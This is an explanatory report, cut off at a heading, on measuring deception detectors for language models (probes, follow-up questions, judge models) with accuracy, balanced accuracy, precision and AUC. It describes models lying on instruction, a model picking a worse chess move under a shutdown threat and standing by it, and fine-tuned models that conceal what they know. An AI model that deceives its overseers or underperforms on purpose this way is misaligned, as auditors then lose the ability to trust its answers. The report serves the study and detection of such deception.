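# Accuracy, AUC and calibration in judging a deception detector on new transcripts

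## What does a deception detector output, and what is a new transcript?

A deception detector is a program that takes a conversation with a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and returns a number for how likely it is that the model lied. Some detectors use only the text, while others use the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. Auditors of AI systems would like to rely on these tools because a model that is concealing something may well deny it when asked.

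Developers build a deception detector using conversations in which they know which replies are lies, then want to use it on conversations in which nobody knows. Three measures describe how well it performs. Accuracy is the share of replies it correctly classifies as lies or honest. AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) is the chance that it gives a randomly picked lie a higher score than a randomly picked honest reply. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it is well calibrated, about 70% of the replies it gives a probability of 0.7 are lies. A detector can do well on one measure and poorly on another, depending on what kind of number it outputs and how the new conversations differ from the old ones.

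In this report, a transcript is one conversation with a language model, ending in the reply that may be a lie. The subject model is the model that wrote that reply.

### What counts as a lie

A wrong answer is not necessarily a lie, because language models also make honest mistakes, including many of the errors that people call hallucinations. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the model gets the same question right under an ordinary question-answering prompt. For example, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered "New York City" when a prompt told it to lie about the capital of France. That answer counts as a lie rather than a gap in its knowledge if the model says "Paris" when it isn't told to lie.

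A workable definition of a lie, then, is a false statement by a model that shows elsewhere that it knows the truth. Most of the work is in showing that the model knows the truth. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) first ask a question neutrally and record the answer, then ask it again under pressure and look for a contradiction. In one of their examples, a model finds the right move in a chess position when the prompt describes the model as a strong player. When the prompt threatens shutdown if its rating climbs too high, the model picks a different move and stands by it when challenged.

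Definitions of lying differ on role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compare every statement with what the model says as its default self, a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. By their definition, a model that plays a flat-earther and denies that the Earth is round is lying. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) require that the model believe its statement is false when it makes it, and they warn that a role-playing model might sincerely adopt the character's view. The definition above matches that of von Klinski and colleagues on this point. None of these groups requires an intention to deceive, although ordinary usage usually does.

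### Three kinds of detector

The simplest kind asks follow-up questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 48 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the particular lie. Some concern lying ("Does it feel bad to say things that aren't true?"), some are plain facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and some are nonsense. They put one question to the subject model right after the suspected lie, note the answer, reset the conversation to where it was, and put the next. The result is a row of 48 ones and zeros, x₁ to x₄₈, which goes into a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that turns a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1:

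z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for known lies and low for known honest replies. A sum of z = 0 gives p = 0.5, and z = 2 gives p = 0.88. A finer version replaces each yes-or-no answer with the difference between the log-probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no", which captures a small shift towards "yes" even if the answer stays "no".

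The second kind, a linear probe, needs access to the subject model's internals. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called activations. A probe takes the list from one layer and computes a weighted sum of it. von Klinski and colleagues compared eight probes from earlier work, which differ mostly in their training data. Most fit their weights by logistic regression, so the formula above can convert the sum to a number between 0 and 1. One of the others is built from a single question, whether the model is a helpful AI. Its weights are the activations at the answer "no" minus those at the answer "yes". Its output might be −3 or 40, depending on how large the model's activations are.

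Probes also differ in which tokens they use. The probe that Cooney and colleagues call Apollo averages its scores over all the tokens of the reply. Their own probe, Did-You-Lie, uses the activations at the subject model's yes or no answer when asked whether it just lied. Apollo's average may not be a reliable probability, because the probe was trained to score single tokens, not whole replies.

The third kind, a judge model, is a second language model that reads the transcript and grades it. Cooney and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro. They gave it the reply and the subject model's written reasoning, but not the system prompt. The system prompt is the block of instructions at the top of a conversation, which would contain any order to lie. The judge graded its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted 8 or more as a lie, a cut-off they chose by judgement and did not tune. Hopkins and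 colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 100 in one version and only a letter in another, A for a lie and B for the truth.

The logistic regression's p has the form of a probability, and so does the probability that a judge puts on the letter A. A projection onto a difference of activations is only a score. A grade is also only a score. In the instructions that Cooney and colleagues gave their judge, everything from 8 to 10 means "definitely lying", so an 8 was never meant as 80%. Even an output in the form of a probability may not be the actual probability of deception. A logistic regression will output 0.88 for a transcript unlike anything in its training data as readily as for a familiar one.

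### Ten transcripts and a threshold

Suppose a detector scores ten transcripts, of which four are lies. A higher score means that a lie is more likely. To turn scores into verdicts someone has to pick a threshold, the score above which a transcript counts as a lie. With the threshold at 0.5 the verdicts come out like this:

| Transcript | Truth | Score | Verdict at 0.5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
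| A | lie | 0.9 | lie | hit |
| B | lie | 0.8 | lie | hit |
| C | honest | 0.7 | lie | false alarm |
| D | lie | 0.6 | lie | hit |
| E | honest | 0.4 | honest | correct pass |
| F | lie | 0.3 | honest | miss |
| G | honest | 0.2 | honest | correct pass |
| H | honest | 0.2 | honest | correct pass |
| I | honest | 0.1 | honest | correct pass |
| J | honest | 0.05 | honest | correct pass |

The table has three hits, one miss, one false alarm and five correct passes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of lies that the detector flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest transcripts that it wrongly flags, here 1 of 6, or about 17%. People often confuse the FPR with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 1 of 4 here, or 25%.

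Both rates change with the threshold. At 0.25 the detector catches all four lies but raises two false alarms. At 0.75 it raises no false alarms but misses two lies.

The base rate is the share of lies among all the transcripts, 40% here. It depends on the set of transcripts rather than the detector, and in experiments researchers usually choose it. Pacchiardi and colleagues assembled 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest replies, and Hopkins and colleagues also used an even split. Lies are unlikely to make up half of a model's replies in everyday use.

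### Data for training, for the threshold and for the test

A detector must be trained and tested on different labelled transcripts, and splitting them at random is not always enough. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on transcripts in which a model says whether a given statement is true. For each subject model they had around 450 statements, with 6 to 12 transcripts per statement. They split the data by statement, using 70% of the statements for training and 30% for testing. If they had split the transcripts at random, the same statements would have appeared in both sets, and a probe could have scored well by memorising which answer to each statement was false.

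Choosing the threshold requires separate data. Cooney and colleagues ran their probes over replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and set each threshold so that 1% of those replies were classified as lies. This method requires no known lies, but it assumes that the replies are honest and that honest replies in the test will get similar scores. If the test's honest replies score consistently higher, the real FPR will exceed 1%, perhaps by a lot. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that some of their test settings would need a different threshold from the rest, and that finding it takes labelled data from the new setting, which a user with new transcripts tends to lack.

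Smaller choices, such as which layer a probe reads, can also leak information from the test set. Von Klinski and colleagues avoided this for most of their probes by choosing the layer on held-out training data. Goyal and colleagues trained each probe 64 times with different random seeds, and their contour plots show the run that did best on the test set, so those plots somewhat overstate performance. The paper's line plots average over all 64 runs and are more reliable.

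### How new is new?

Any transcript outside the training data is new in some sense, but the word covers very different distances.

A new transcript differs least from the training transcripts when it has an unseen question of the same kind, with the same subject model, topics and instruction to lie. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested this case on the 30% of their transcripts they had set aside. A transcript on a new topic differs slightly more. To test that case, the same group left out one category, such as mathematics, trained on the rest, and tested on the category they had left out.

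New kinds of lie are a bigger change from the training data. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their detector on lies GPT-3.5 produced when prompted to lie. Their tests included a role-play in which the model sells a breed of dog prone to illness and a buyer asks about its health. The prompt gives the model a sales quota but no instruction to lie. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on lies that a system prompt had ordered, then tested them without refitting on cases such as a model that denies knowing an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. Hopkins and colleagues trained on half of their lie types and tested on the other half.

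This step can fail because training lies tend to share something besides being lies. If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, a detector can do well by detecting the instruction. von Klinski and colleagues built a test against such shortcuts. They took a model's honest answer and its in-character false answer to the same question and placed both under the same persona prompt, so a detector can't use the prompt to tell them apart. Such a transcript can contain a familiar question and still be new, because the prompt no longer indicates whether the answer is a lie.

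A new transcript can also come from a new subject model, and how easily a detector can be applied to it depends on the kind of detector. Any chatbot can answer yes/no questions, so Pacchiardi and colleagues could fit their detector on GPT-3.5 and apply it unchanged to LLaMA, a different family of models, and to Alpaca and Vicuna, two chatbots built on LLaMA. (This Alpaca is a model, not the related instruction collection of the same name.) A probe is harder to transfer because its weights refer to positions in one particular model's activations. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for each of 31 subject models, which ranged from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Good results from this approach would show that the training method works on new models, which is a weaker claim than saying that an already trained detector does.

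The last kind of lie is one that developers have trained into a model. A prompted lie is caused by something in the conversation. Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, can make a model lie without leaving any sign of the cause in the transcript. Cooney and colleagues made 13 such models, known as model organisms. One of them behaves as if every user were a woman. It uses feminine word endings when it translates a user's sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. These models are probably the nearest available stand-in for what worries auditors most, a model that acquired something to hide during its training. They are still imitations, because the fine-tuning examples came from a model that was given a system prompt.

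The ordering is rough. Real tests often take two steps at once. For example, the LLaMA models that Pacchiardi and colleagues used were from a new family and were also fine-tuned to lie. Difficulty also doesn't always rise as expected, since their detector did better on fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 than on the role-plays.

### Two meanings of "calibrate"

Papers on lie detection use "calibrate" in two senses. Cooney and colleagues "calibrate the threshold" on Alpaca replies, meaning that they choose a cut-off. Hopkins and colleagues worry that a model's probabilities may be "poorly calibrated", meaning that the probabilities may not match how often the model lied. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of language models that make predictions, uses the second sense, in which a model that states 40% confidence should be right 40% of the time. Researchers can check probes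 in the same way, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) draws calibration curves for probes that look for high-stakes conversations instead of lies.

Setting a threshold does not show whether a detector's scores are accurate probabilities. None of the six honest transcripts in the table scores above 0.7, so a threshold of 0.7 gives an FPR of zero on those six. If we multiply every score by ten and move the threshold to 7, the detector flags the same transcripts, but a score of 8 cannot be a probability. From here on, "calibration" refers only to probabilities, and "setting a threshold" means choosing a cut-off from data, whichever term the original paper used.

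## What does accuracy show, and when does it mislead?

Accuracy is the share of transcripts that a detector classifies correctly. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector correctly classifies eight of the ten transcripts in the table, three deceptive and five honest, so its accuracy is 80%.

A different threshold can change this figure. At 0.65 the detector also misses transcript D, and accuracy falls to 70%. At 0.15 it flags eight of the ten transcripts, four of them honest, and accuracy falls to 60%. At 0.25 it raises two false alarms, and at 0.75 it misses two lies. Accuracy is 80% at both thresholds because it counts the two kinds of error equally, but someone who mainly fears a missed lie would much prefer 0.25.

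### How accuracy depends on the mix of transcripts

Take N transcripts and write b for the base rate, the share that are lies. There are b × N lies, and the detector catches b × N × TPR of them. There are (1 − b) × N honest transcripts, and it passes (1 − b) × N × (1 − FPR) of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives:

accuracy = b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − FPR)

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes accuracy as a weighted mean of two success rates, the share of lies caught and the share of honest transcripts correctly cleared, with the base rate setting the weights. For the ten transcripts at a threshold of 0.5, accuracy is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.833 = 0.8, as before. If lies are rare, nearly all the weight falls on the honest transcripts. If the same detector judged a set in which 1% of transcripts were lies, its accuracy would be 83.25%. If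 it caught none of those lies but raised false alarms at the same rate, its accuracy would still be 82.5%.

The formula takes the TPR and FPR as given. On new transcripts they usually change along with the share of lies, and a single accuracy figure can't separate the two effects. If this detector's accuracy dropped from 80% to 76%, it might have become worse at spotting lies, or it might be exactly as good as before but tested on a set where 90% of transcripts are lies.

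### When lies are rare

A much better detector, with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, would catch 95 of the 100 lies in a set of 100,000 transcripts. It would also flag 1% of the 99,900 honest transcripts, which makes 999 false alarms.

| | Lies | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Passed | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The detector is right about 98,996 of the 100,000 transcripts, so its accuracy is 99.0%. A program that never flags anything is right about 99,900, or 99.9%. Judged by accuracy alone, the detector is worse than this program, even though it finds 95 lies that the program misses.

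The 99.0% also gives no hint of how often a flag is right. That is precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are lies:

precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

Here it is 95 out of 1,094, or 8.7%. For the ten transcripts at 0.5 it was 3 out of 4, or 75%, although that detector is far worse by both TPR and FPR. Its advantage is that 40% of its transcripts are lies. Holding the better detector fixed and changing only the base rate gives these results:

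| Base rate | Accuracy of the detector | Accuracy of never flagging | Precision of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.0% | 50.0% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 98.6% | 90.0% | 91.3% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 49.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 8.7% |

As the base rate falls, accuracy rises slightly while precision drops sharply. Baygin and colleagues work through a similar example with a weaker classifier, whose precision falls from 88.9% to 0.8% as the base rate goes from 50% to 0.1%.

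Precision also determines whether a detector is more accurate than the program that never flags. Each correct flag adds one right verdict relative to that program and each false alarm removes one, so more than half of the detector's flags must be right. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, this requires a base rate above about 1%.

Published classifiers can fall below this baseline. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pooled results for 3,653 models that sort human statements into truthful and deceptive. They estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% on evenly split data and 83.6% on datasets in which one class made up 90% of the statements. The higher figure makes the models look better on the lopsided datasets, but always guessing the larger class would have been 90% accurate there.

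### Screening for spies with a polygraph

Lie detection in people has the same problem. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and US agencies have used it to screen employees for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of that practice, includes a table of the expected results of one test at two thresholds, for a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. The accuracy and precision below are calculated from the table's counts.

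| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 99.5% |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The threshold with 99.5% accuracy lets eight of the ten spies through. Passing everybody without a test would be 99.9% accurate.

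The National Research Council assumed a test with an "accuracy index" of 0.90 for both columns. The index describes a test's performance across its whole range of thresholds, so it is closer to AUC than to the share of correct verdicts. The same index can go with accuracies as far apart as 84.0% and 99.5%. The Council thought 0.90 was better than polygraphs achieve in practice. It expected the orders of magnitude to hold, but warned against taking the exact counts literally because they rest on a simple assumption about how scores are distributed.

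The same test looks very different in a criminal investigation, where perhaps half of the suspects are guilty. The National Research Council gives the figures for a test with an index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the deceptive people. Among such suspects, 81% of those who fail are deceptive. Among employees with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, 0.4% are. Detectors for language models invite the same mistake, because researchers often test them on sets in which half of the transcripts are lies. Precision measured on such a set is almost worthless as a forecast for everyday use. (A changed base rate also makes a detector's probabilities wrong, for related reasons.)

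A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the example with 100,000 transcripts, about one transcript in 1,000 is a lie, but about one in 12 of the flagged ones is. Reading the 1,094 flagged transcripts to find 95 lies may be well worth the effort if the reader can recognise a lie. The Council made a similar point about medicine, where doctors sometimes screen for rare conditions with an imperfect test because a better one exists for people who screen positive. It found no such follow-up test for the polygraph, and advised that agencies, if they use the polygraph at all, treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Follow-up is also a weak point for language models, because a human reader may not know what the model believes.

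### What balanced accuracy repairs

Balanced accuracy gives lies and honest transcripts equal weight, however many there are of each:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + (1 − FPR)) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the accuracy formula with the base rate set to 50%, so the two measures agree on an evenly split test set. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing metrics for image analysis, also lists this relation. Whatever the proportion of lies, a program that never flags anything has a TPR of 0 and an FPR of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, and the detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% scores 97%. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy because their test sets differ in the proportion of lies.

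Balanced accuracy reverses the ranking of the two polygraph thresholds. The threshold that catches eight spies scores 82%, and the one that catches two scores 60%.

Another argument for balanced accuracy is that it helps in comparing models. A detector flags a share of transcripts equal to FPR + b × (TPR − FPR), where b is the share that are deceptive. If the detector has the same TPR and FPR on two subject models, the gap between their flagged shares is the gap between their true lying rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. This factor, known as Youden's J, equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, J is 0.94, so true lying rates of 1% and 3% produce flagged shares of 1.94% and 3.82%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing judge models partly because a high J helps to reveal such differences.

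Balanced accuracy still depends on the threshold. The ten-transcript detector has a balanced accuracy of 83% at a threshold of 0.25, 79% at 0.5 and 75% at 0.75. A badly placed threshold can reduce a good detector's balanced accuracy to chance. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe with an AUC of 0.936 on one set of lies but a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5, because none of the lies scored above the threshold.

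Balanced accuracy also doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists this among the measure's limits, along with its insensitivity to precision. The detector above, for example, has a balanced accuracy of 97% but a precision of only 8.7%. The weight that balanced accuracy gives each error depends on the number of transcripts in each class. With 100 lies and 99,900 honest transcripts, one more missed lie lowers the TPR by 1/100, while one more false alarm raises the FPR by 1/99,900, so a missed lie counts as much as 999 false alarms. Plain accuracy counts the two errors equally, and few auditors would choose either weighting.

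It is better to state openly how many false alarms the detector raises for each lie it catches. It catches 95 lies that would otherwise be missed and raises 999 false alarms, or about 10.5 per lie. It is worth using if missing a lie is more than 10.5 times as bad as raising a false alarm. At its stricter threshold, the polygraph wrongly fails 19.5 loyal employees for each spy it catches. Moving to the looser threshold catches six more spies and wrongly fails another 1,559 employees, about 260 for each extra spy. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to those employees.

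### Thresholds chosen on the test data

The calculations so far use a threshold fixed before the test. If a researcher instead tries every threshold on the test transcripts and reports the highest accuracy, that figure will tend to be too high, because the chosen threshold also fits chance patterns in those transcripts.

If a detector's scores are pure noise, four lies and six honest transcripts can fall in 210 equally likely orders from highest score to lowest. Some threshold classifies at least seven of the ten transcripts correctly in 120 of these orders, and at least eight in 45 of them. So a worthless detector has a 21% chance of matching or beating the 80% accuracy that the detector in the table reaches at its best threshold. On new transcripts with the same mix, no threshold on the random scores would average more than 60%, the accuracy from never flagging a transcript as a lie.

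Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere (2019), in *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection*, measured a stronger version of this effect in research on human lies. Researchers in that field rate statements on cues such as richness of detail, then fit a formula that weights the cues to separate lies from truths. Of the studies from 2010 to 2017 that reported an accuracy, 81% computed it on the same statements used to fit the formula.

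To see how much this matters, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated datasets of 40 to 1,000 people, half of them liars, with 100 simulations at each size. With 40 people and 19 cues unrelated to lying, the usual method gave accuracies of up to 84%. They then simulated 19 weakly informative cues and checked each fitted formula on a new sample of the same size. For datasets of 40 to 240 people, which are typical of the field, the usual method overstated accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points (range 6 to 29). The overstatement stayed within 5 points only with more than 320 people.

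They also reanalysed real data on Scientific Content Analysis, a technique for judging statements that several US agencies have taught their staff. When they fitted and tested a formula on the same statements, its accuracy was 61.5%, significantly better than chance. They also used leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the formula to all statements but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every statement. Accuracy fell to 51.3%, no better than guessing.

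These figures overstate the effect of choosing only a threshold, because Kleinberg and colleagues also fitted the weights of up to 19 cues. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* isolates the effect of the cut-off by drawing samples from a large pooled database and picking the best cut-off score in each one. This overstated the TPR by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. The estimated share of healthy people correctly classified stayed within about a point of its true value.

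Researchers who build automated classifiers mostly avoid the cruder error of testing a model only on its training data. Loconte and colleagues, including Kleinberg, found this error in only 29 of 6,136 models. But only 24% of the models were tested on a separate dataset, where accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower on average than within a single dataset. Cross-validation doesn't reveal this additional loss, because the statement left out comes from the same source as the rest. The new samples that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated also came from the same population, so their 12-point loss doesn't include any loss from a change of topic, speaker or kind of lie. Thresholds set in advance can also fail badly on new transcripts, but the test result then shows the failure.

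### Why accuracy still matters

Accuracy measures how often a detector's verdicts are correct at the threshold in use. This matters because people act on those verdicts, for example when deciding whether to open an investigation, and a lie that scores just below the threshold is still missed. At its preset threshold, the probe that Al Zami and colleagues describe caught none of the lies in that set. Its AUC of 0.936 did not show this failure, but its TPR and balanced accuracy did. Accuracy also suits a judge model that answers only "lie" or "honest", because such a model gives no score to rank or to read as a probability.

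Accuracy's dependence on the mix of lies and honest transcripts is useful when the test transcripts are a random sample of those the detector will judge. Accuracy then estimates the share of verdicts that will be right in use, while balanced accuracy estimates what that share would be if half the transcripts were lies. At a base rate of 0.1%, however, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts contains about one lie, which is far too few to estimate a TPR.

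The usual solution is to measure the TPR and FPR on a test set with plenty of lies, then apply the formulas to a range of plausible base rates. The National Research Council took this approach, reasoning that the true base rate in a screening programme is unknown but can be roughly bounded. For a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, base rates between 0.1% and 1% all give an accuracy of about 99%, while precision runs from 8.7% to 49%. Errors in the FPR matter almost as much as errors in the base rate. If the FPR is 2% on the new transcripts instead of 1%, precision at a base rate of 0.1% falls from 8.7% to 4.5%, while accuracy is still 98%.

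## What does AUC measure, and what does it leave out?

Accuracy, balanced accuracy and precision each describe a detector at a single threshold. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, summarises the detector's performance across all possible thresholds, so nobody has to choose one first.

### Drawing the ROC curve

Start with a threshold above every score, so that the detector flags nothing, then lower it step by step. At each step, plot the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis. The ten transcripts give these points:

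| Threshold just below | Newly flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (above all scores) | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | A (lie) | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | B (lie) | 2/4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | C (honest) | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| 0.6 | D (lie) | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 0.4 | E (honest) | 3/4 | 2/6 |
| 0.3 | F (lie) | 4/4 | 2/6 |
| 0.2 | G and H (honest) | 4/4 | 4/6 |
| 0.1 | I (honest) | 4/4 | 5/6 |
| 0.05 | J (honest) | 4/4 | 6/6 |

Each lie moves the curve up by 1/4, and each honest transcript moves it to the right by 1/6. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up to the top left corner and then across. Random scores produce a curve that stays near the diagonal, where the TPR equals the FPR. The two polygraph thresholds in the National Research Council's table are points on a single curve, the first with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 16%, and the second with a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 0.4%.

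The area under this curve consists of three rectangles. The curve has a height of 2/4 up to an FPR of 1/6, then 3/4 up to 2/6, then 1 for the remaining 4/6:

AUC = 1/6 × 2/4 + 1/6 × 3/4 + 4/6 × 1 = 21/24 = 0.875

### Counting pairs

Counting pairs gives the same number. Pairing each of the four lies with each of the six honest transcripts makes 24 pairs. A and B each outscore all six honest transcripts, D outscores five, and F outscores four, so the lie has the higher score in 6 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 21 of the 24 pairs.

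The two methods agree because the plot can be divided into 24 equal cells, one for each pair, with a column for each honest transcript and a row for each lie. When the falling threshold reaches an honest transcript, the curve's height is the share of lies already flagged, which are the lies that outscore that transcript. C's column has two cells under the curve, for A and B. E's column has three, and the other four columns have four each. A cell is under the curve exactly when its lie outscores its honest transcript, so the area under the curve is the share of pairs in the right order.

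If a lie and an honest transcript have the same score, the threshold passes both at once, so the curve cuts diagonally through their cell. Half of the cell is under the curve, so the tie counts as half. If F had scored 0.4 instead of 0.3, it would have tied with E, and AUC would have been 21.5/24, or 0.896.

Ties matter for judge models with coarse grades. In the extreme case, a judge answers only "lie" or "honest". The ten verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 give 15 correctly ordered pairs, 8 ties and 1 wrongly ordered pair, so AUC is 19/24, or 0.79, with each tie counted as half. The balanced accuracy at that threshold is also 0.79, because the two measures are always equal for a detector with only two possible outputs.

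An AUC of 0.875 means that, given one deceptive and one honest transcript chosen at random, the detector has an 87.5% chance of scoring the deceptive one higher. This is different from getting 87.5% of verdicts right. An auditor has a harder task, because they don't know in advance that exactly one of two transcripts is a lie.

### What leaves AUC unchanged

Replacing every score s with g(s), where g is a strictly increasing function, can't change AUC. Higher scores stay higher and tied scores stay tied, so each pair of a lie and an honest transcript counts the same as before.

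Halving is one such change. It takes A from 0.9 to 0.45 and every other score lower still, so a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing, and accuracy drops from 80% to 60%. AUC is still 0.875. (The change must be strict. Rounding scores to whole numbers can create ties, as the two-verdict judge shows.)

AUC doesn't depend on the base rate either. If W is the number of pairs in the right order, with ties counting half, then for L lies and H honest transcripts:

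AUC = W / (L × H)

Copying every honest transcript 100 times multiplies both W and H by 100, so the factor cancels. The ten-transcript detector would then put 2,100 of 2,400 pairs in the right order, which is 0.875 again, even though the base rate has fallen from 40% to 0.7%. In simulations for *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) also found that their ROC curves didn't change when they increased the negatives from 1,000 to 10,000 and kept 1,000 positives.

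However, the added transcripts have to resemble the old ones. Suppose a researcher adds six honest transcripts of small talk, all scored 0.01. Every lie scores higher than these, so 45 of 48 pairs are in the right order and AUC rises to 0.94. The detector is no better at distinguishing lies from the original honest transcripts. Two AUCs from different test sets are comparable only if the honest transcripts are about equally hard to distinguish from lies. Pooling transcripts from several subject models can also distort AUC.

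Both properties help in comparing detectors. AUC can compare a probe with outputs from −3 to 40, a judge with grades from 0 to 10 and a logistic regression on the same transcripts without putting their scores on one scale. Test sets can also differ in their share of lies. In the settings that Hopkins and colleagues built, Qwen3-235B lied 20.1% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 41.7%. The program that never flags anything would be more accurate on Qwen3-235B's transcripts than on GPT-OSS-120B's, but its AUC would be 0.5 on both, because every pair is a tie.

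An auditor can't use AUC to decide whether to act on a score of 0.6, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores and would be the same if every score were halved or multiplied by 100. For the same reason, a high AUC is not evidence that the scores are accurate probabilities. AUC also doesn't show how many flags will be wrong. If the honest transcripts are copied 100 times, AUC stays at 0.875, but a threshold of 0.5 flags three lies and 100 honest transcripts, so only 2.9% of flags are correct (the precision).

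### AUC or accuracy?

In their August 2026 study on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins and colleagues report AUC instead of accuracy because accuracy depends on a threshold, which may be a bad one if a model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. AUC measures only how well the detector ranks transcripts.

This is a good reason when the question is whether a detector has learned anything that carries over to new kinds of lie. Suppose a detector's scores for both honest and deceptive transcripts are half as high on a new kind of lie. It appears to fail completely at a threshold of 0.5, but it still ranks the transcripts as well as before, and halving the threshold would restore every verdict. The probe of Al Zami and colleagues is a real example of good ranking with a badly placed threshold.

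AUC also needs no threshold, which removes the temptation to choose one on the test data. With the best threshold for the ten transcripts, random scores have a 21% chance of reaching 80% accuracy. Their chance of reaching an AUC of 0.875 or more is only 3.3%, because this happens in 7 of the 210 possible orders of the transcripts.

A detector's user still has to choose a threshold without the labels that would show which one is best. If the scores have halved, the user has to notice and adjust the threshold. An AUC of 0.875 shows that good thresholds exist, but it doesn't help an auditor find them. In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) similarly consider it too optimistic for a measure to assume the best threshold every time, because the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the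 next.

The difficulty is smaller for an auditor who starts with the highest-scoring transcripts and reads until time runs out, because that auditor uses only the ranking. But AUC depends on the whole ranking, including transcripts the auditor never reaches.

### Equal AUC, different results at 1% FPR

Two detectors can have the same AUC but catch very different shares of deceptive transcripts at the low FPRs a user would tolerate. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two classifiers, each with an AUC of 0.8, which we can treat as deception detectors and call Early and Late.

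Early spreads the scores of lies evenly between 0 and 1 and gives most honest transcripts scores near 0. Many lies therefore score higher than almost any honest transcript, but some score very low. Late spreads the scores of honest transcripts evenly between 0 and 1 and gives most lies scores near 1. Few lies therefore score low, but many honest transcripts also score high.

The ROC curves follow from the score distributions. For Late, a threshold t gives an FPR of 1 − t, and a share t⁴ of the lies scores below it. A similar calculation works for Early:

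Early: TPR = FPR^(1/4)

Late: TPR = 1 − (1 − FPR)⁴

| FPR | TPR of Early | TPR of Late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17.8% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 31.6% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 56.2% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 84.1% | 93.8% |

Among 10,000 transcripts with 100 lies, each detector raises 99 false alarms at an FPR of 1%. Early catches about 32 lies and Late catches about 4.

The curves cross at an FPR of about 28%, and beyond that Late is better. If an auditor had to catch 95% of lies, Late would wrongly flag 53% of honest transcripts and Early would flag 81%, so neither would be much use.

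Each cell in the table gives a TPR at a fixed FPR. The threshold is set so that a chosen share of honest transcripts scores above it, and the TPR is the share of lies that score above it. If those honest transcripts come from the test set, the result is a point on the ROC curve and shows the TPR that the detector's ranking can achieve at that FPR. If they come from elsewhere, like the Alpaca replies that Cooney and colleagues used, the FPR on the test set may differ from the chosen one, so it needs to be reported along with the TPR.

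Measuring low FPRs also requires many honest transcripts. With six, the lowest FPR above zero is 17%. Even with 100, an FPR of 1% depends on a single transcript.

Partial AUC is a compromise between one point and the whole curve: the area under the ROC curve between an FPR of zero and some limit. Dividing it by the limit gives the average TPR over that range. With a limit of 10%, Early averages 45% and Late 18%, while random scores would average 5%. No rule sets the limit, so it is best to choose it before seeing the results. Papers differ on whether they divide by the limit. The undivided areas here are 0.045 for Early and 0.018 for Late, which look very poor to a reader who expects a scale from 0.5 to 1.

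### An AUC below 0.5

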